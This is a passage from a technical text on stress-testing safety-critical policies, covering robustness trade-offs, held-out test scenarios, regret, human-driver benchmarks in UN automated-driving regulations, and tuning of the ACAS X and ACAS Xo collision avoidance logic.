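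The textbook also varies the hand-written rule's altitude and time thresholds, one at a time, which gives two more curves. Both are worse than the optimised curve because, for a given level of safety, the optimised policy needs fewer advisory changes. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy improves safety or reduces advisory changes without making the other worse, and these policies form the Pareto frontier. A designer who has set a maximum acceptable collision probability can use the frontier to find the policy that meets it with the fewest changes.

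The curve also helps a designer choose between remedies. Lowering the penalty for advisory changes moves the policy along the curve, making it safer but increasing the number of changes. Stronger manoeuvres or a more accurate solver can shift the whole curve, improving safety without extra changes. It makes sense to look for such improvements before accepting more alerts.

For stress scenarios, the two axes can be the cost in the ordinary model and the cost in the extreme one. Waiting is then at (0.01, 0.20) and alerting early is at (0.05, 0.05), so neither dominates the other. Alerting early saves 0.15 in the extreme model but adds 0.04 in the ordinary one, so it is worthwhile when 0.15p > 0.04(1 − p), which again means p above 21%. People who disagree about p can use the plot to see the same trade-off and work out which values of p would change the decision.

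### Measured costs and gains

The collision avoidance tests with different pilot models give one measure of the drawbacks of robustness. When pilots were forgetful, the logic designed for forgetful pilots led to about half as many near mid-air collisions as the fixed-delay logic, but it alerted slightly more often. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer found that it also reversed its advice in 0.072% of encounters, about three times the rate of the fixed-delay logic. If every pilot responded after a fixed delay, the extra alerts and reversals would bring no benefit. Still, TCAS alerted in 47.5% of the same encounters, more than three times as often as either version, so the drawbacks of allowing for forgetful pilots were small compared with the gain from optimising the logic.

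In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared eight ways of training simulated robots to cope with errors in their observations. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers of three types, which could change every sensor reading by a limited amount at each step. The table compares the policy that scored highest without an attack with the one that had the highest worst-case score. A policy's worst-case score is the lowest of its average scores against the strongest attackers of each type.

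| Robot | Policy | Score without attack | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Best without attack | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | Best in the worst case | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | Best without attack | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | Best in the worst case | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | Best without attack | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | Best in the worst case | 5,585 | 4,644 |

Choosing the more robust policy lowers the ordinary score by 16%, 26% and 13% on the three robots. It raises the worst-case score by about 30% on the first two and makes it 25 times as high on the third, Walker2d. All eight methods compared try to resist attacks. A policy trained only for ordinary conditions might score higher without an attack, which would make the drop in ordinary score larger.

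Some of the methods do worse than another method both in ordinary conditions and in the worst case. On HalfCheetah, one called Radial scored 4,054 without an attack and 4,028 in the worst case, and the table's more robust policy beat it on both measures. A small gap between ordinary and worst-case performance can mean that a policy is mediocre in both.

Andam and colleagues' own methods maximise the ordinary score subject to a limit on how much an attack may reduce it. During training, the weight on robustness rises when the reduction exceeds the limit and falls when it stays within the limit. A stricter limit did not always help. With one type of attacker, one method scored 4,680 on HalfCheetah when the limit was 20%, but only 888 when the limit was 10%. Very strict limits may have made the task too hard to learn.

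Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of disturbances, including changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength. They compared 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones in 220 settings, on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and a strong reference policy 100. The robust group led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 points under the strongest. Both groups got worse as the changes grew, so robust training delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Part of the robust group's advantage came from stronger underlying algorithms.

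In another of their tests, a robot arm had to open a drawer without overloading its joints. Domain randomisation produced a policy that opened the drawer about 99.6% of the time in conditions outside its training ranges, but it exceeded the joint limit budget in every run. A method that also penalised joint costs opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the budget in 84% of runs. Training in varied conditions does not reliably protect a requirement that is missing from the objective.

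Planning for the worst case can also make good solutions harder to find. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) studied a planner that had to push a T-shaped block into position. The planner simulated many sequences of actions, each in several randomised models, and ranked the sequences by their worst, average or best result. Ranking by the best result usually performed best, while ranking by the worst result generally performed worst and deteriorated further as models were added. The researchers suggest that randomisation affects which solutions the planner can find, as well as how robust they are. If every sequence fails in at least one model, worst-case ranking may give the planner little guidance, but best-case ranking can still identify a sequence that works in some models.

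In some problems, a policy can be made robust with little loss of ordinary performance. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) examined systems that respond linearly and whose costs grow with the square of the error. The robust policy greatly reduced worst-case costs without substantially increasing ordinary ones. The problems had only two dimensions and two time steps, and the smooth costs probably helped. An alert, by contrast, is a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in the model can cause a large change in cost.

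### Keeping some scenarios out of training

Once designers have trained a policy on a scenario, that scenario is no longer an independent test of the policy. A good score on it could mean that the policy learned a general skill, or only a response that works in that scenario. The same problem arises if designers never train on a scenario but keep adjusting the policy until it passes, as Stroeve suspects may have happened with ACAS Xa and its standard simulations.

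*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) retrained a driving policy on adversarial scenarios and measured its failures at two settings of the scenario generator. On the scenarios used for tuning, failures fell by 100% at one setting and 43% at the other. On a separate set, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%. Reporting only the best tuning result would have suggested that retraining eliminated the failures, when more than 60% of them remained on the separate set.

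The policy also drove differently in the separate scenarios. Average acceleration rose by 27% in the tuning scenarios at one setting, but fell by 98% and 131% in the separate ones. The researchers concluded that the policy made aggressive manoeuvres to avoid familiar dangers and became more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

It is better to hold out a whole family of scenarios for testing than to split individual scenarios at random. A failure search produces many near-copies, and if some go into training and others into testing, the test mostly measures memorisation. The old TCAS generator had twenty encounter classes, so a designer could optimise for sixteen and test on the other four. If the policy also improves on those four, what it learned probably applies beyond the encounters it trained on.

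A less demanding test uses familiar disturbances at values outside the training range. Chen and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid robot.

| Disturbance | Range in training | Value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of each body part | 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Motor noise | Up to 10% of the limit | 20% of the limit |
| Delay before an action | 20 to 60 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds |

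These settings test whether the policy can cope with more of the same disturbance, but not whether it can cope with a new kind. Combined disturbances are harder to handle. When Chen and colleagues applied several at once, the two strongest algorithms both fell below half their normal scores.

After retraining against an adversary, designers should run a new search on the new policy. Replaying the old failures can show whether a fix works, but the new policy may fail elsewhere. The search should also include a different type of adversary. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the HalfCheetah policy with the highest ordinary score scored 4,681 against one type of attacker and 3,728 against another. Their final results may also be somewhat optimistic, because they used the full set of attacks to choose which version of each policy to report.

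If a policy fails in a held-out family of scenarios and the team changes the policy in response, that family no longer provides an independent test, and the next test needs a new one. Families of extreme scenarios take effort to build, so it is sensible to keep some back from the start and run them only when a design is nearly final.

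## Deciding which failures to design against

A stress test can return hundreds of failures, and fixing one can cause others, so a team has to choose which ones justify a change to the policy. It can ask five questions about each failure, in this order:

1. Is it an artefact of the simulator?
2. Could any feasible policy have avoided it?
3. How likely is it, and how severe?
4. What would preventing it cost in ordinary operation?
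5. Does another safeguard already cover it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. Replaying a run to look for a simulator fault may take an hour, but measuring the drawbacks of preventing the failure can mean optimising a new policy and simulating a million encounters. An early answer can also make the later questions unnecessary. If the failure occurs only because of a fault in the simulator, there is no need to estimate its probability.

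### Four illustrations

The four failures below are illustrations with invented frequencies, though the last one follows a pattern that Stroeve found in simulation.

In one test, an intruder gains 300 ft in one second and hits an airliner that was passing safely above it. A replay shows that the altitude jump happened where the test software joined two pieces of recorded track, so the software should be repaired and the test rerun. If only the reported altitude had jumped, the failure would go on to the next question, because a faulty altimeter can produce such a report in real flight.

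Suppose a glider with no transponder crosses an airliner's path. TCAS and ACAS X locate other aircraft from their transponder replies, so they never detect the glider, and no choice of policy would help. The team should leave the policy as it is, but the danger is still real, so they should report it to the people who choose the sensors and decide which aircraft must carry transponders.

In one scenario, two aircraft are about to pass 500 ft apart vertically. Eight seconds before they pass, the upper one dives hard and comes within 100 ft of the lower one. The lower pilot needs five seconds to respond to an advisory, and in the remaining three seconds an acceleration of 0.25 g moves the lower aircraft only about 36 ft. A policy could prevent this close approach only by moving aircraft farther apart before every such pass, in case one of them dives.

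If one pass in 10 million ends in a dive, alerting on every pass takes 10 million alerts to prevent one near mid-air collision. The textbook's penalties make a collision as bad as 100 changes of advisory, so if each alert counts as one change, the alerts are worthwhile only if more than one pass in 100 ends in a dive. Even if a collision were as bad as 100,000 changes, the break-even point would be one pass in 100,000, which is 100 times the assumed rate of dives. The verdict is to accept the failure and record it as a known risk.

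*The slow pilot.* A pilot responds so late that the system has already reversed its advice, and a near mid-air collision follows. The geometry is ordinary, one pilot in 50 is this slow, and nobody else has time to step in. A policy that allows for slow responses could avoid the failure. It also appears to add few alerts, since in the pilot-response tests the logic built for variable delays alerted only slightly more often than the logic built for fixed delays. The team should therefore design against this failure. It should then test the new policy with pilots who actually ignore the advice, because waiting longer for a slow pilot also delays the reversal that those encounters need.

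### Testing whether a failure was avoidable

An avoidable failure is one that some feasible policy would have prevented in the same scenario. Adaptive stress testing searches for disturbances that make a policy fail. To check whether a failure was avoidable, the tester can instead keep the disturbances from the failing run fixed and search over the advisories. If no sequence of advisories prevents the collision, the failure was unavoidable.

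Whether a failure is avoidable depends on which actions count as feasible. In the textbook problem, a level aircraft at the intruder's altitude with 11 seconds left cannot escape under the current advisories, because it needs 12.5 seconds to gain 50 m with an ordered climb of 5 m/s. If the designers added an advisory to climb at 10 m/s, the same aircraft would gain 50 m in 10 seconds and escape.

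Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on the information available to the policy. A search over a recorded run can use events that happened after the policy had to decide. Suppose an intruder will either climb or descend six seconds before the aircraft meet, with equal probability, and the other aircraft must commit to a direction before then. With hindsight, every run has an escape, but any real policy will choose the wrong direction half the time. A fairer test gives the comparison policy only the information that the tested policy had, and averages over the events that could have followed.

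For small problems, designers can estimate how many failures are avoidable by optimising a new policy in the evaluation model and comparing it with the original. In the pilot-response tests with forgetful pilots, the logic built for fixed delays had about twice as many near mid-air collisions as the logic built for such pilots. Roughly half of the failures were therefore avoidable on average, although the comparison does not identify which ones. The true share could be higher, because the logic built for forgetful pilots was optimised to limit alerts as well as collisions.

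### Rules of responsible driving

Most driving policies have too many states for that calculation. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used rules about responsibility instead. They found that adaptive stress testing tends to return collisions that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into a stopped car. This happens because the search looks for likely disturbances that lead to a collision, regardless of who causes it. Improving the policy can make the problem worse, because it removes avoidable collisions and leaves the unavoidable ones.

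The simulated car followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance as it approached a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The original reward had the usual form, with a penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian for a run without a collision.

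The new reward used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules give a minimum safe distance, based on speed, response time and braking. When two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, each has to respond properly, for example by braking at a certain rate. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. That fraction also replaced distance in the final penalty, to steer the search towards runs in which the car behaved badly. (The printed formula subtracts more points as the fraction rises, which would do the opposite, so it probably contains a sign error.)

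The researchers trained one adversary with each reward, sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, it slowed as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of them for more than 25% of the run. In one of these, sensor errors caused it not to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

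Part of this improvement comes from the definition itself, because the new reward gives no credit for collisions in which the car behaved properly. But the search still found collisions that met the stricter definition, and an engineer can learn more from those.

The results also depend on the settings. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) with their braking rate of 0.7 g, the minimum safe distance is then about 9 m. A response time of one second would raise it to about 22 m, so the rules would apply much earlier.

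A car that obeyed every rule, and so isn't responsible for a collision, might still have been able to prevent it by stopping earlier for a pedestrian who looked unsteady. Corso and colleagues also note that the rules classify an action as improper only when a collision is already imminent, so a car that arrives at the crossing too fast and then brakes as hard as it can might escape blame for a collision it caused several seconds earlier.

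In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to keep the search from finding the same failure repeatedly. With two cars and two pedestrians, the search found 25 failures using the original reward, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car. The researchers then added a bonus for paths unlike those already found.

| Failure | Original reward | With the bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
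| A pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

The bonus uncovered ten failures that pointed to possible weaknesses in the policy, but pedestrians still caused 60% of the failures on the list. Corso and colleagues suggested combining the two rewards in future work.

### Regret

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between the best achievable result and the result the policy achieved. If every policy would fail, the regret is zero. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used regret to generate training environments that are difficult but solvable.

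In one experiment, an agent had to find its way through a maze where an adversary had placed the walls, the goal and the starting point. When the adversary was rewarded only for making the agent score badly, it tended to build mazes in which the goal was unreachable, and the agent learned nothing useful from them.

A method called PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the adversary for the difference between their scores. The adversary earns nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents get the same score. It earns a reward when the second agent solves a maze that the first cannot. If quicker solutions score higher, the adversary earns the most for the easiest of these mazes, so the difficulty rises gradually as the first agent improves.

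The researchers designed mazes by hand and tested the trained agents in them. Each figure in the table comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Pure adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random environments | 0% | 0% |

They also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. They limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds. Once they removed the limit, the pure adversary made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training, whereas the task remained solvable with PAIRED.

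These experiments are about training, but regret can also help sort the failures of a finished policy. Regret corrects the passive behaviour that robust optimisation produced when a collision was certain in the extreme model. The policy accepted a 30% chance of collision in the ordinary model to avoid the 0.01 penalty for an alert in the extreme one.

| Action | Regret in the ordinary model | Regret in the extreme model | Largest regret |
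|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No alert | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

Minimising the largest regret leads to the alert. Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks where the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. If some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then a policy that minimises the largest regret will do so too. In collision avoidance, there is often no such policy. When an intruder might either climb or descend at the last moment, each case has an escape, but no single policy succeeds in both.

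Regret filters out unavoidable failures but ignores probability. In the example where an early alert is better only if the extreme model applies in more than about 21% of encounters, minimising the largest regret favours the early alert even if that model can never apply. Designers therefore still need to ask how likely the extreme scenario is.

Regret is also hard to estimate, because testers rarely know the best achievable result. PAIRED uses the second agent's score instead. If both agents fail in a solvable environment, the estimated regret is zero and their shared weakness goes unnoticed. Two agents that learn in the same way from the same environments may well share weaknesses.

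Chance can also make the estimate too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the second agent's best run with the first agent's average. Suppose two identical policies succeed in half of their runs, by luck. With four runs each, the second agent succeeds at least once about 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 although neither policy is better. This bias matters less in a maze with fixed walls than in collision avoidance, where random accelerations can decide the outcome. Comparing averages, with both policies facing the same disturbances, would remove it.

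It is therefore worth checking a high estimate with more runs and a low one with a stronger comparison policy before dismissing a failure as unavoidable.

### Comparing a machine with a human driver

Regulators can compare an automated car with a human driver instead of finding the best possible policy. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this idea to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It covers roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", a standard that considers both how likely a collision is and whether it can be avoided.

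The regulation's guidance covers three kinds of dangerous event, in which another vehicle cuts in, suddenly leaves the lane ahead, or brakes hard. It offers two models of a competent and careful driver for deciding which cases are preventable. In one, the driver can only brake. Once a vehicle has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g.

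Suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 8 m/s (29 km/h) slower than the automated car and keeps its speed. If braking builds up steadily, the model driver needs a gap of about 16 m to avoid a collision. A machine that began braking after 0.3 seconds, instead of the model driver's 1.15, would need only about 9 m. If the gap is between 9 and 16 m, the model classifies the collision as unpreventable even though the machine could have avoided it.

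This is the main objection to a human benchmark, and the regulation partly addresses it. According to the guidance, a system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The human model is therefore a minimum, but it may still become the target in practice because, unlike the broader requirement, it comes with exact numbers to test against.

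The model driver can be too lenient in another way. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes the regulation's two models as reproducing the short-term behaviour of a driver who reacts to an emergency. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing a queue forming in the next lane. Even an unpreventable collision may deserve a design change, since the system can make it less severe. Regret measured by injury or impact speed would include that benefit, which a label of preventable or unpreventable misses.

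The choice of reference driver can change the result substantially. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has compared its system with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In the cut-in example, a distracted driver who responds two seconds later needs a gap of about 32 m, twice the model driver's gap. Matching the average of all real drivers, including distracted and drunk ones, is therefore easier than matching an attentive driver.

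New rules for fully automated driving keep the human comparison but leave more of the method to the manufacturer. According to UN News (2026), vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules in two votes, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and one under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted in favour under the 1998 agreement.

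UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force in late 2026. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

In a meeting report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative described the new rules as relying less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. Manufacturers would also have to explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that allows them to combine several approaches, including reference drivers, without presuming that any one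 is better. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data about human drivers.

That flexibility makes sense for systems that work in very different conditions, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a comparison its system is likely to pass. An assessor could check this by repeating the classification with another reasonable driver model and seeing which failures change from unpreventable to preventable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), regulators plan to consider the official guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, after the regulation is due to take effect.

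### Likelihood and severity

Aviation regulators set stricter probability limits for more severe failures. For equipment failures on large airliners, certification guidance uses approximately these limits.

| Effect of the failure | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | Once in 10 million flight hours |
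| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

Regulators wrote these limits for equipment that breaks, whereas a collision avoidance policy can fail with every component working. The limits can still help judge a stress-test failure. For example, if a policy collides in 40% of encounters of a certain kind, it meets the catastrophic limit only if such encounters happen less than once in 400 million flight hours.

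One objection to using a probability cut-off is that nobody can measure such low frequencies reliably. Suppose a failure happens whenever a certain disturbance exceeds five standard deviations in one direction. If the disturbance is Gaussian, the probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. If it has a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the probability is about 4 in 10,000, nearly 1,500 times as high. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, designers would ignore the failure if they assumed the Gaussian distribution but design against it if they assumed the Laplace.

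A lack of recorded cases is only limited evidence that an event is rare. The US encounter model was built from 411,867 encounters. If those were a random sample and included none of a particular kind, the usual 3/n calculation would put that kind's frequency below about 7 in a million, with 95% confidence. The sample is too small to show that the frequency is below one in 100 million. For vertical rates above 5,000 ft/min, we can't infer even the 7-in-a-million limit, because the researchers discarded those readings as outliers.

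Probability limits are still useful if the team applies them to the highest frequency that the evidence allows. If the failure falls below the limit even then, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If it falls below the limit only with a lower estimate, the cheapest next step may be to collect better data, as Drumm recommended for TCAS. If better data are impossible to get, the team has to decide mainly on severity and the cost of prevention.

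### Ordinary costs and catastrophic failures

The team can measure the side effects of preventing a failure by running the changed policy in ordinary encounters and counting the extra alerts, reversals and new collisions. They can compare collisions prevented with collisions caused without deciding how many extra alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision. But this comparison requires realistic encounter frequencies, which the stress encounters for TCAS version 7.1 did not have.

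If preventing a failure only adds alerts, the team has to weigh a small, frequent harm against a large, rare one. A cost-benefit test can then lead the team to neglect catastrophic failures. Suppose a change to the policy would prevent one collision in 10 million encounters but add one alert in every thousand encounters. With the textbook's penalties, the extra alerts add an average of 0.00001 per encounter and the prevented collisions remove only 0.0000001, so the change fails the test by a factor of 100. But those penalties were chosen for a teaching problem, and few people would treat the loss of two airliners as equivalent to 100 changes of advisory.

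Raising the collision penalty helps, but the result then depends on a penalty value that people may never agree on. Designers can instead set a maximum collision probability, as with the textbook's trade-off curve, and then minimise the ordinary objective. Once the total risk reaches that limit, a policy cannot accept more collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

The limit has to apply to the combined rate of all failures. A thousand failures that each happen once in a billion flight hours add up to one failure per million hours, so a team that compares each failure with the limit separately could approve a policy that exceeds it many times over. Testers can divide the limit among categories of failure and reserve some of it for failures they have not found.

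A strict limit can require a large increase in alerts for a tiny reduction in estimated risk. If pilots then start to ignore the alerts, the real risk may rise. When no policy meets the limit without unacceptable drawbacks, the team may have to restrict where the system operates.

### Relying on another safeguard

Another safeguard can justify leaving a failure alone only if it works in the situations where the policy fails. Suppose air traffic controllers resolve 90% of dangerous encounters overall but only 50% of those in which the avoidance system fails, because both fail more often in crowded airspace. Using the 90% figure would understate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

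Analysts can also easily count a safeguard twice. The radar tracks used to build the US encounter model came from airspace where controllers were keeping aircraft apart, so the frequency of dangerous encounters in the model already reflects much of their work. Reducing the estimated risk again to allow for controllers would make the system look safer than the evidence supports.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Over Überlingen, the controller's instruction to one crew contradicted the TCAS advisory. A test of TCAS alone, which assumed that the controller would catch its mistakes, would have missed this failure. The simulation has to include the controller, with a realistic chance of giving an instruction that conflicts with the TCAS advisory.

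## Using failures the policy is not optimised for

A team that decides not to optimise for a failure can still act on it. It can change a cost that applies to every encounter, build a separate mode, limit where the system operates, or add a monitor with a fallback. It can also record how close the policy came to failing, and keep the scenario to test later versions. Work on ACAS X and the airspace around it includes an example of each.

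### Changing a cost that applies everywhere

Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months to prepare for a flight test in August 2013. In each round, the developers optimised the ACAS X logic, simulated it alongside TCAS, and listed the areas where it did worse. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. For each fault, they looked for the term in the cost function that governed it, changed that term, and optimised again. If no existing term fitted, they could add one. This was much faster than editing rules by hand, which had taken nearly six years for a small number of changes in TCAS version 7.1.

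All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but pilots would have struggled to follow the first. It reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. That is about one reversal every two seconds, but the usual pilot model assumes that pilots take about three seconds to respond to a changed advisory, so they would not have had time to respond to one reversal before the next.

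The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. This stopped the repeated reversals, and the final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

Raising the penalty for an action increases the benefit needed to justify it. With the textbook's penalties of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a change of advisory, a reversal is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of collision by more than one percentage point. Raising the penalty for a change to 0.05 moves that threshold to five points. This threshold applies in every encounter, so the policy also stops issuing reversals that would have cut the risk by three or four points. With an infinite penalty, the policy cannot issue a second reversal even when an intruder changes direction twice and the reversal would cut the risk from 60% to 10%.

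The effect of a ban on second reversals also depends on whether designers apply it during or after optimisation. In a Markov decision process, the optimiser can account for the ban only if the state records the first reversal. If it does, the resulting policy can delay the first advisory until the right direction is clearer. If designers add the ban to a finished table, the table's values will have been calculated as if more reversals were allowed.

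In the first three rounds, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS overall but gave more orders to climb or descend, which disturb pilots and controllers the most. The developers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. By the ninth round, ACAS X gave 28% fewer of these orders than TCAS. As a side effect, it strengthened an earlier advisory 6% more often, because it now started with the mildest advisory and issued a stronger one only if the aircraft kept getting closer.

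The final risk ratios cover near mid-air collisions that the system failed to prevent and those that it caused.

| Near mid-air collisions | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Not prevented | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Caused by the system | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

(The two TCAS figures add up to 3.52%, so one of the printed numbers is slightly off.) For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without an avoidance system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X.

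### A separate mode for parallel approaches

Changing a shared cost works poorly when two kinds of flying need different settings. Parallel approaches are an example. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during these approaches. Kochenderfer and colleagues had left them out of the planning model because the risk is small unless somebody makes a mistake, even though the aircraft fly close together.

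TCAS already alerted too often during parallel approaches. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that pilots often switched off its climb and descend advisories during these approaches. At San Francisco, 92.6% of the advisories detected over six months came from parallel approaches.

The developers responded by creating a separate mode called ACAS Xo. The crew selects the aircraft on the neighbouring approach, and the mode applies special logic to that aircraft and the ordinary logic to all others.

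Smith tuned five of the logic's 46 settings for this mode, using 100,000 simulated pairs of approaches to runways 3,000 ft apart. The flight paths came from a library of about 140,000 recorded approaches. Smith made large deviations up to 1,000 times as common relative to small ones, and included blunders such as lining up with the wrong runway. Each combination of settings received a score, with lower scores better:

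0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate,

where the unnecessary alert rate is the share of harmless encounters that trigger an alert. After simulating 40 combinations, Smith fitted a statistical model that predicted the score of untested ones, and used it to choose 80 more. With these weights, one extra near mid-air collision in the test set counted as much as about 1,300 unnecessary alerts.

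The table compares the best combination with TCAS on the tuning set and on two sets that played no part in the tuning.

| Test set | Near mid-air collisions with no system | With TCAS | With ACAS Xo | Unnecessary alerts, TCAS | Unnecessary alerts, ACAS Xo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flight paths (tuning set) | 1,429 | 7 | 2 | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| Generated, with many blunders | 877 | 2 | 1 | 13.3% | 2.2% |
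| Generated, sideways deviations only | 156 | 17 | 3 | 18.1% | 4.2% |

Smith then restored the ordinary logic's settings one at a time, which showed why one version could not do both jobs. Restoring the ordinary range threshold for slowly closing aircraft raised the rate of unnecessary alerts from 12.9% to 70.9%. Restoring the ordinary limit on how long alerts can continue raised near mid-air collisions from 2 to 10.

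This remedy does optimise for rare blunders, and some of the simulated behaviour went beyond anything seen in real parallel approaches in poor visibility. But the separate mode limits the effects to a situation the crew can recognise.

The mode depends on the crew to select it, choose the correct aircraft, and switch back afterwards. In 2013, Smith still listed an easy way to change modes in flight as further work. The settings may also suit only the runway spacing used for tuning. When two aircraft were at the same altitude, ACAS Xo alerted if they were within about 2,125 ft of each other. That works for runways 3,000 ft apart, but some parallel runways are only 700 ft apart, where the same settings would probably cause alerts on normal approaches.

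### Recording the margin before breakdown

A pass or a fail does not show how close the result was, so Smith also measured how much time the new mode had to spare. In these tests, the neighbouring aircraft blunders across the other's path at the worst combination of speeds and positions. Suppose a near mid-air collision would happen T seconds after the blunder begins, and the threatened aircraft needs t_m seconds to respond and climb or descend clear. The latest useful alert then comes at

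t_c = T − t_m.

Subtracting the time of the actual alert gives the margin. The results below are for runways 3,000 ft apart and a pilot who responds after five seconds, with times measured from the start of the blunder.

| Blunder | Latest useful alert | Actual alert | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes course by 30° | 9 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| Changes course by 45° | 4 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Turns at 1° per second | 22 s | 20 s | 2 s |
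| Turns at 3° per second | 9 s | 10 s | −1 s |

ACAS Xo coped with a 45° change of course but not with a turn of 3° per second, the standard rate in instrument flying. The simulated 45° change happens instantly, which is physically impossible but makes the blunder easy to detect. The early part of a gradual turn looks much like normal flight.

In the worst-case tests, the mode began to fail when the turn rate exceeded 2° per second or the change of course exceeded 45°. The turning failures came from late detection, because an early enough alert would have left time to escape at every turn rate tested, up to 5° per second. A stronger climb would have helped little, since raising the vertical rate from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min gained at most about one second by Smith's calculation. Smith recommended putting more emphasis on turning blunders, but the thesis does not report a redesign.

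Margins also help a team compare remedies. In a turning blunder, each extra 500 ft between the runways allows about two more seconds for an alert. Removing the pilot's five-second delay, for example by having the autopilot respond, would gain about five seconds. When the margin is small, a small error in the assumptions can change the outcome. At 45°, the margin is only one second, so a pilot who took seven seconds to respond instead of five would be too late.

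A margin applies only to the version and conditions tested, and it does not measure how often the blunder happens. The team has to measure the margin again whenever the logic changes.

### Operating limits

Smith describes US rules that allow aircraft to make independent parallel approaches in poor visibility only if the runways are at least 4,300 ft apart, unless the airport has special monitoring. Smith reports that these standards came from simulations of worst-case blunders. The extreme tests therefore led to a limit on how aircraft operate, without any change to the collision avoidance logic.

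An operating limit keeps the system away from conditions where it is known to fail, or where nobody has shown that it works. The stunt-driving researchers chose the conditions for their real-car tests in a similar way. The drawback is that the system can be used less. For example, at airports with closely spaced runways, the spacing rule reduces landings in bad weather and causes delays.

A limit also works only for conditions that someone can check in advance, such as the distance between runways. An airport cannot limit how sharply a pilot will turn by mistake. Designers also need to retest the system at the new limit. With runways 3,500 ft apart, the latest useful alert for a turn of 3° per second would come after about 11 seconds instead of 9. But ACAS Xo might also alert later because the turning aircraft would start farther away, which could offset some of the extra time.

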